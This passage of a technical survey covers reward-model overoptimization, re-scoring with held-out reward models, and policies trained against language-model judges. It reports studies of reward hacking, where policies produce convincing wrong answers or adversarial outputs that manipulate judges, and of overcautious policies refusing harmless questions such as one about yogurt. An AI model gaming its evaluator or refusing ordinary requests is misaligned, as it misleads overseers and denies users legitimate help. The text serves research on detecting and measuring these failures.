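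Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 2.6, which limits true gain to 2.3σ even if the KL budget is larger. Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of 2.6 at about n = 34. With 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, which corresponds to n of about 16,000. The limit on true gain rises to only 4.2σ, although there is 500 times as much data.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the value of n that gave each proxy its highest average gold score. They then fitted a line in √log M to these peak gains. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, this line explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a line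 in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

The evidence is therefore strong for slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variance. When the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. Across all settings, the square-root formula explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variance. Its advantage was clearest for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

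The experiment has several other limits. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they weren't for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected, though the formula fitted anyway. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one. Finally, the formula describes the best achievable gain, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn downwards, and it cannot be used to measure how much quality a policy loses when it is optimized too far.

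The formula is a reason to check how much data each scorer in a safety plot was trained on. If the cost model was trained on far fewer comparisons than the reward model, a KL budget that suits helpfulness may already be too large for harmlessness.

### When one axis fails before the other

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a policy is trained on two rewards that stop being useful at different points. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words of a reply match a reference reply. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of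 the text's quality and variety.

When they trained on either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell. They call the reward at the peak the proxy point. They then fitted a surface showing how true quality depended on both rewards. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. In training, a method that aimed for the values at the surface's peak did better than one that aimed for the separate proxy points, and setting the targets 10% higher or lower also reduced quality.

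On a two-axis plot, training past the peak of true quality on one axis can remove a policy that belongs on the front. For example, between an early and a late checkpoint of the same run, the training scores might rise from 1.5 to 3.0 on both axes. Over the same period, true helpfulness might rise from 1.2 to 2.0 while true harmlessness falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The plot would show the late checkpoint ahead on both axes, so the early one would drop off the front. Both belong there, because the late checkpoint is more helpful and the early one is more harmless.

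The error is also likely to vary along the front. Policies near the harmless end put the most weight on the cost model and optimize against it hardest, so they may pass its peak first. The safest policy could then be in the middle of the front. A researcher can't locate the peak by testing only the two ends, because Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best values for a combination of rewards differ from those for each reward alone.

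Their experiment supports these possibilities but doesn't show that they occur on real safety plots. Neither reward came from human preferences, and neither measured harm. The experiment also had only one measure of true quality, while a safety plot has two, which may conflict.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution but less rare under a heavy-tailed one, whose probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, other policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

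Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy that behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives responses that score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives responses that score above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average rises by about the same amount, and the divergence is 0.002. Raising the average of a normal distribution with a variance of 1 by 15 would take a divergence of about 112. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference policy, because nearly all its responses are unchanged.

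A low KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that a score is accurate. However, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy tails. Scores from the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores also found nothing dangerous, since a policy that used the best input found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of about 13. Heavy tails remain possible, because the larger model's scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

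If real reward models have light tails, the decline Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In their example, the scorer is unbiased, because its error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so the average quality of the selected responses returns to zero as the selection threshold rises. A validation test that checks only for average bias would miss this problem. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

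A different penalty can limit score inflation from heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that can more strongly penalize large increases in the probability of rare responses. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average score can then no longer grow without limit at a fixed divergence, though a policy can still lose true quality within that limit.

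Researchers can check for the problem by looking at the distribution of scores behind each average. If a few responses account for most of a policy's gain, researchers should read those responses before presenting the gain as real. A harm rate is less vulnerable to extreme scores because each response adds at most one to the count of harmful responses.

### What gold-model experiments cannot show about people

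A gold reward model is an imperfect copy of human preferences, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model's labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxies learn to overrate them too, and gold scores can keep rising after people would have started to rate the policy lower. A developer therefore can't rely on the turning point of a gold curve to decide when to stop training for human users.

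Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to try to make the comparison more realistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the size gap imitates the complexity of human preferences, which a finite network can't fully capture. But making the gold model larger doesn't make its errors independent of the proxies' errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the team acknowledges that substantial correlation between reward models could keep the results from applying to people.

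Gold labels are also more consistent than human ones, since people disagree with each other and change their minds. Aouad and colleagues imitate part of this inconsistency with noisy labels, which sometimes mark the response the gold model scored lower as the better one. But this noise is random, so it would not reproduce a shared human habit such as favouring answers that merely look well researched.

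Policies can also fool human raters. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. They did not expect their own policies to be able to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can. A more capable policy might find weaknesses in human judgment that no fixed gold model has.

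Overoptimization still isn't just an artefact of gold models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that researchers have studied it in user studies as well as controlled experiments. The gold-model results are best evidence for how the gap between a training score and a fixed standard grows and how it depends on data and model size. They are much weaker evidence for how large the gap will be when the standard is human judgment, and the gold-model experiments did not measure harmlessness.

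## Re-scoring the same policies with held-out reward models

If a policy raised its score by exploiting one reward model's errors, a reward model with different errors should show a smaller gain. A researcher can check this without training new policies or collecting human ratings:

1. Freeze the policies. Fix the list of policies on the plot, including the baselines and the reference policy, and stop adjusting them.
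2. Save the responses. Have every policy answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, and store the text.
3. Score the stored text with the training scorers, then with a held-out reward model for each axis.
4. Redraw the front from the held-out scores and note which policies joined or left it.

Scoring the same saved text with each reward model ensures that only the scorer changes. Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions for successive versions of a policy with crowdworkers' preferences, and the predicted Elo scores were much too high. But the reward model had scored single replies to conversations written by other models, while the crowdworkers had talked with the tested policies at every turn. When the team ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, much of the gap disappeared, so both the different conversations and the reward model's errors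 had inflated the predictions.

Raw scores from two reward models can't share an axis, because each model has its own zero point. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a separate set of several thousand samples. This aligns the zeros but not the spread of the scores, so comparing win rates against the reference policy is safer. The input format also matters. For example, users of Hugging Face's *gpt2 large harmless reward model* have to format conversations as in its training dataset, HH-RLHF.

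The judge in *MINT* (2026), a method for balancing several objectives, is frozen but not held out, because the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model scores candidate responses during training and evaluates the finished policies.

Re-scoring is also cheap, since each stored response needs only one pass through another reward model.

### Splitting the preference data in half

A developer with enough preference data can set some aside to train a held-out scorer. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and tracked the scores from both.

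The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, every policy was trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gave 49 combinations per experiment.

The training and held-out scores agreed closely at first but later separated, with the held-out score lower. In the team's main example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Such a gap shows that the training score is inflated, but it doesn't show that the policy is getting worse. If the held-out score is still rising, further training may be improving the responses.

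Larger reward models were better both for training policies and for distinguishing between them. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model. After 200,000 training samples, scores rose more steeply with policy size when the held-out model was larger. Part of this difference may arise because reward models that predict preferences less confidently give scores that are closer together. Even so, a small held-out model can give similar scores to policies of unequal quality.

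Bai and colleagues call these experiments "not conclusive" because the two reward models may fail in the same ways. Both learned from the same crowdworkers, following the same instructions, and mostly from responses by 52-billion-parameter models. The two scores could therefore stay close even while a policy exploited a habit the crowdworkers shared. The experiments also used one overall score per response, so they did not test whether a trade-off front changes shape when re-scored.

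Splitting the data makes each reward model slightly less accurate. According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

### Re-scoring MAESTRO and its rivals

Lee and colleagues re-scored complete fronts. Their method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning to train the LLaMA-2-7B policy that takes its weighting from the prompt, with extra practice on the weightings it handles worst. They compared MAESTRO with several other ways of producing a front:

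- MORLHF trains a separate policy for each weighting.
- Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups average the weights of specialist policies.
- Panacea trains one policy and builds the weighting into its parameters.
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts target reward scores in the prompt and fine-tunes the policy on responses that achieved them.

Training used two GPT-2-large reward models, one for each half of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness model has a test accuracy of 73.7%, and the helpfulness model, Hugging Face's *gpt2 large helpful reward model*, reaches 72.6%. For the second set of scores, Lee and colleagues replaced both with reward models that had played no part in training and re-scored every method's existing responses. The new harmlessness scorer was Harmless-RewardModel, which Nicholas Kluge Corrêa released in 2023.

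MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF prompts, while RiC's front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods. MAESTRO's lead therefore does not depend entirely on the two GPT-2 models. Lee and colleagues plot the held-out fronts but don't report their size, so readers can't calculate how much of the lead remained.

Lee and colleagues attribute RiC's collapse to its training method. RiC learns to reproduce responses that received particular scores from particular reward models, so it may learn those models' quirks instead of the qualities they are meant to measure. In later rounds, it also uses the reward models to filter new responses. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the other methods optimized the same two reward models.

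RiC was already behind with the training scorers. Lee and colleagues measure each front by its hypervolume, which for two axes is the area between the front and a fixed point below all the policies. On BeaverTails, the hypervolumes averaged over five runs were 10.59 for MAESTRO, 9.48 for Bone Soups, 8.79 for Rewarded Soups, 7.72 for Panacea and 6.60 for RiC. Switching to held-out scorers therefore appears to have widened an existing gap.

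### Refusals of harmless questions

The HH-RLHF results revealed a fault in the training harmlessness model. When the prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, policies refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training model rewarded these refusals, while the held-out model penalized them. On the held-out plot, in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, putting more weight on harmlessness lowered both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

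The training data probably explain this. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues observe that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on such prompts. A reward model trained only on these conversations has few examples in which refusing is a mistake.

Bai and colleagues had a similar problem earlier in their project, when many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

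The held-out scorer may also be wrong about yogurt. Neither a refusal nor an accurate answer hurts anyone, so under a strict definition of harmlessness they should score about the same. A harmlessness model that scores the answer much higher may be partly measuring helpfulness. A reward model's zero has no fixed meaning, so the sign change that Lee and colleagues report for the same response between the two scorers is hard to interpret. A better check is to score a refusal and a normal answer to the same question with both models, then compare which one each model scores higher and by how much.

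Lee and colleagues trust the BeaverTails results more because they consider its prompts genuinely harmful. If refusing is the correct response, a scorer that rewards all refusals does no damage. But BeaverTails includes the earlier question about hunting animals for fun, which MAESTRO refuses at the harmlessness end, so some of the problem may remain.

BeaverTails is better for comparing how well the methods optimize, because the known fault affects it less. But its prompts all deserve a refusal, so it cannot reveal a policy that refuses too much. The warning in the HH-RLHF results matters more when choosing an assistant that will also answer ordinary questions. Plotting harmful and innocent prompts separately would show both how well the methods optimize and whether the policies refuse too much.

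### When both scorers make the same errors

A held-out scorer removes only the errors it doesn't share with the training scorer. In the earlier best-of-16 example, quality and the training scorer's error each had a variance of 1, and selection raised the mean of each by 1.25.

Now add a held-out scorer whose error also has a variance of 1 and correlates with the training scorer's error at r. A response with an error of 1 on the training scorer then has an average error of r on the held-out scorer. Selection raises the held-out error by 1.25r in addition to the true gain of 1.25, so

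held-out gain = 1.766(1 + r)/√2

where 1.766 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Error correlation r | Training gain | Held-out gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

At r = 0.5, the held-out scorer still overstates the improvement by half. The measured gain drops by about 0.6 from the training scorer to the held-out scorer, but the training score is actually inflated by 1.25. The drop understates the inflation whenever the errors correlate positively.

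The assumed amount of error is realistic. A scorer whose error variance equals the variance in response quality gives the higher score to the better of two random responses 75% of the time, which is close to the test accuracies of Lee and colleagues' training scorers. The match is rough because the human labels in those tests also contain mistakes.

Correlated errors can also distort the shape of a re-scored front. If r is 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, a true gain of 1.25 on both appears as 1.50 for helpfulness and 2.25 for harmlessness.

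The two sets of scores aren't enough to determine r. On unselected responses, the scorers in this example correlate at (1 + r)/2, which is 0.75 when r is 0.5. Two scorers with independent errors would also correlate at 0.75 if their error variance were 1/3. The held-out gain is 75% of the training gain in both cases, but true quality makes up only half of the training gain when the errors correlate and 75% of it when they are independent. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings.

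The correlation on ordinary responses is still useful as a baseline. If a policy's held-out gain is well below what the correlation predicts, its training has probably exploited reward-model errors that ordinary responses seldom trigger.

### Choosing a held-out reward model

Based on the table of dependence, the best held-out reward model is probably one that differs from the training scorer in its preference data, base model and annotators. Size also matters, since Bai and colleagues found that larger held-out models separated policies more clearly. A judge can also re-score the policies, though its errors may overlap with the training scorer's too.

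A held-out reward model must be accurate on the responses in the plot as well as independent. Its accuracy on its own test set can be misleading, because optimized policies write different responses from the ones in that set. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on comparisons between responses from three sources. Its accuracy was 74% for responses from their early models, 70% for those chosen by best-of-n selection, and 67% for those from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They take the decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

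A researcher should test each candidate reward model on pairs of responses from the plotted policies, in which people have marked the better response. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a poor candidate but not to rank two similar ones. The pairs should include policies from all along the trade-off front, since a reward model that judges responses well at the helpful end may fail on the refusals at the other end.

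Public benchmarks are an easier way to screen candidate reward models. They contain pairs of better and worse responses, and a reward model's score depends on how often it ranks the better one higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that results on existing benchmarks were only weakly related to the performance of policies optimized with the same reward models.

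Kim and colleagues mostly studied mathematics, where the correctness of an answer can serve as true quality. They used 14 reward models and two policies. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, and each reward model selected its favourites from samples of increasing size. For each reward model, the team fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the reward scores and to true quality, then calculated a degree of overoptimization:

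γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. γ was closely related to how well policies performed after best-of-64 sampling or reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning experiments, r² was above 0.7, so a straight line explained more than 70% of the variance. But calculating γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs to find a less demanding substitute. The table gives r² between the benchmark scores and γ for four of them, with correctness as true quality and the mathematics model MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy.

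| Better responses | Worse responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One written by a person, then expanded by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One GPT-4o response in three styles | One GPT-4o response in three styles | 0.41 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.89 |

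RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the weakest design for mathematics. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by length or style without judging the reasoning. Rewriting one response in several styles helped much less than collecting responses from several models.

A benchmark that predicts γ well can still be poor at predicting the final policy's performance. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with performance after reinforcement learning, while the best design for predicting that performance exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using γ to check a benchmark, not as the target when designing one.

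Their evidence on safety is much more limited. They tested nine reward models by best-of-16 sampling, and GPT-4o-mini classified each selected response as refusing or complying with a harmful or harmless request. Scores on RM-Bench, another public benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with safe behaviour. The team's own design had a positive rank correlation of just over 0.6, but its r² was not significant. With nine models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, nearly one time in ten.

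Their experiments also set a harder test than a held-out scorer has to pass, because they measure how well a reward model works when developers optimize against it. Nobody should optimize against a held-out scorer. The lessons about test pairs still apply, so the better and worse responses should be similar in length and style and come from several models.

### How checkpoint selection uses up a held-out scorer

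A held-out scorer stops being held out once its scores influence which policies appear on the plot. Suppose a developer saves 16 checkpoints during training, all with the same true quality, and the scorer's errors make their average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer plots the highest-scoring checkpoint, it will appear about 0.18 better than it is, on average. The score of a baseline with a single checkpoint isn't inflated this way, so the developer's method can appear better even when it isn't.

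Testing on new prompts removes only the part of this bonus that came from the original test prompts. The scorer will still overrate traits of the chosen checkpoint that persist across prompts, such as a slightly more confident tone.

Selection on held-out scores is often informal. A developer may look at the held-out front, change the KL penalty and retrain until the front improves. The policies were never trained on the held-out scores, but those scores still influenced their development. Trying several held-out scorers and publishing only the most favourable front causes the same bias.

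Lee and colleagues took care to separate the prompts they used for selection from those they used for evaluation. They chose settings for two of the methods they reimplemented on a validation set that did not overlap with their evaluation prompts. They also left out one step of Bone Soups because its released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Scorers need a similar separation, with each one assigned to a single role:

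| Role | When the developer uses it | What its scores can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorer | Throughout training | The policies' weights |
| Development scorer | Between runs and when comparing checkpoints | Settings, checkpoints and stopping points |
| Final scorer | Once, after fixing the list of policies | Only the published plot |

Only the final scorer is held out. Before training starts, the developer should write down the scorer's exact version, input format and prompts, and the rule for choosing which policies to plot. Every method should have the same number of checkpoints to choose from. If the developer changes a policy because of the final front, the final scorer becomes a development scorer, and the new policy needs a different held-out scorer.

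A developer who can't find enough outside reward models can extend Bai and colleagues' design by splitting the preference data into three parts and training one scorer on each. The developer can then select checkpoints without using the final scorer, but all three models would still reflect the annotators' habits.

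## When policies are trained against language-model judges

A judge can replace a reward model in training if a developer turns its verdicts into numbers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, showed judges a mathematics problem with a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the judge's probability of answering "Yes" relative to "No". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges rate responses to open-ended requests on a scale of 0 to 9, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

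Both studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the responses with positive results more likely.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write answers to school mathematics problems and judge them without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou compared the judge's pass rate with accuracy on an answer key that played no part in training:

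gap = pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects.

Before training, the judge accepted 72% of answers, and 21% were correct. It accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. After two rounds of training, the pass rate was 94%, accuracy was 20% and the gap was 0.74. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the gap barely changed, which suggests that the judge's rewards caused the gap to widen.

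More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, so a researcher has to measure the gap for the reference policy too to find out how much training added. An inaccurate judge can also produce a gap of zero. If 80% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones, each kind of error affects 8% of all answers, and the two cancel out.

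The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy started at about 84% on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09.

When the judge picked the best of 16 programs written by a smaller model for each of 120 coding problems, the gap also widened, from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures when an automated optimizer rewrites prompts to raise a judge's scores, though its test sets were small.

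### How the choice of judge affects exploitation

Wang asked whether a policy exploits a judge faster when the judge itself is weak, or when the judge has only a small lead in ability over the policy. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of school mathematics problems. Eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families supplied the rewards in 42 runs, which covered 12 combinations of policy and judge. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers before training, then measured the fooled fraction:

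h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

The table shows results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy on new problems was 33% before training. FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. An h of 0 means no change, and an h of 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | h | Accuracy after 150 steps |
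|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |

No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. In four control runs that rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards explain its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so it might not have learned much from a perfect judge either.

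Policies exploited judges less deeply when the judges had a higher AUC. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and h was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size was a poor predictor across families.

The evidence on speed is weaker. h reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3B Qwen judge than with the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had a bigger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one. If the size of the lead determined the speed, the bigger lead should have delayed exploitation. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about judges weaker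 than the policies they train.

### Whether errors transfer between judge families

To test whether errors transfer, Wang used Llama-3.2-3B to rescore wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. The paper doesn't separately define the resulting measure, h_L, but it is presumably h calculated with Llama's acceptance rates. For answers accepted by the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, h_L was between 0.07 and 0.36. For those accepted by the 1.5B judge, it was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other. The figures for the 7B judge are less certain because they include some correct answers that Wang's scoring program had misread as wrong.

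A weak second judge like Llama can accept many wrong answers even when h_L is near zero, because the formula measures only the excess over its ordinary mistakes. Llama accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before any training. From that baseline, an h_L of 0.05 means that it accepts 48%, and an h_L of 0.36 means that it accepts 65%.

Zhou found more transfer to some judges. After policy training, the false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge more than three times the policy's size. Wang's formula gives 0.17 for Llama and 0.65 for Gemma. The comparison is rough because Zhou's rates cover all wrong answers, including those the training judge rejected.

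Requiring judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to agree did not solve the problem. All three accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run with the least transfer, and 65% on average over three runs. Zhou attributes this to the judges responding to how convincing an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent across all wrong answers, all three would accept 12.5% of them. If the errors are independent only within each group, all three accept (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%. Training that makes more wrong answers convincing raises every judge's false-positive rate.

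Using the panel of three judges as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B judge that was not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which errors spread beyond the training questions. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say they didn't know. When a judge wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the model mostly repeated it only for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

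A judge's errors about a whole category of questions spread much further. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in the training set. Yue and Vance traced the effect to those 12 verdicts by changing them by hand. When they blocked the "I don't know" reply, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

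Judges from four laboratories shared this error. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training against a majority vote of five judges still led the two models to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that they could answer before training. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't show this loss, so it could fail to appear at all in a plot scored by a panel that makes the same error.

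### Predicting which judge errors a policy will exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses that a given policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 patterns of response that contain no real solution but that some judges accept, even though these judges could see the correct answer. Before training, they measured each pattern's exposure:

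exposure = 256 × (share of the starting policy's responses with the pattern) × (judge's false-positive rate for the pattern)

Each training step had 256 responses, so exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards a pattern earns per step at the start of training. For example, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses has an exposure of 1.2.

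Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against seven judges in 36 main runs. The original model very rarely produced the patterns that could fool the judges, with only 19 examples in 174,760 responses, so they added these patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses in which it fooled the judge was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two tests in a row.

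In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only 2. In six further runs with just two added patterns, the policy again always exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first.

Some predictions failed. In four runs, a fixed rule imitated a repair to the judge by rejecting one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would dominate next in three of them. A test of whether adding more examples of a pattern made the policy more likely to exploit it fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Exposure also failed to predict which pattern would take over later. Once one pattern appears in most responses, its acceptance rate becomes the group average, and only a pattern that passes more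 often can gain.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts; high exposure alone was not enough to cause it. On hard problems, a response that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to receive a reward. Under GRPO's formula, a single accepted response out of eight has an advantage of 2.5, while each accepted response has an advantage of 0.5 when six of the eight pass.

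Researchers who audit a judge therefore need to know both how often the policy writes each kind of bad response and how often the judge accepts it.

### Reasoning judges and adversarial outputs

Some judges give a rating immediately, while reasoning judges first write an analysis of the response. Liu and colleagues compared the two on open-ended requests, using a large judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard in place of people. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings, and also trained the reasoning judges on its written analyses. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

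Before policy training, both non-reasoning and reasoning judges agreed closely with the gold judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3. But the gold judge eventually gave lower ratings to policies trained with non-reasoning judges, even as the ratings from their training judges approached the maximum. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges, the training and gold ratings both kept rising.

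A plot scored by the gold judge would have made the second group look successful. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently produced adversarial outputs, which manipulated the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the manipulation did not help.

The same policy also did well when GPT-4.1 was the judge, on different prompts and in direct comparisons instead of ratings. It scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, above several much stronger models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another version, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2%. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark.

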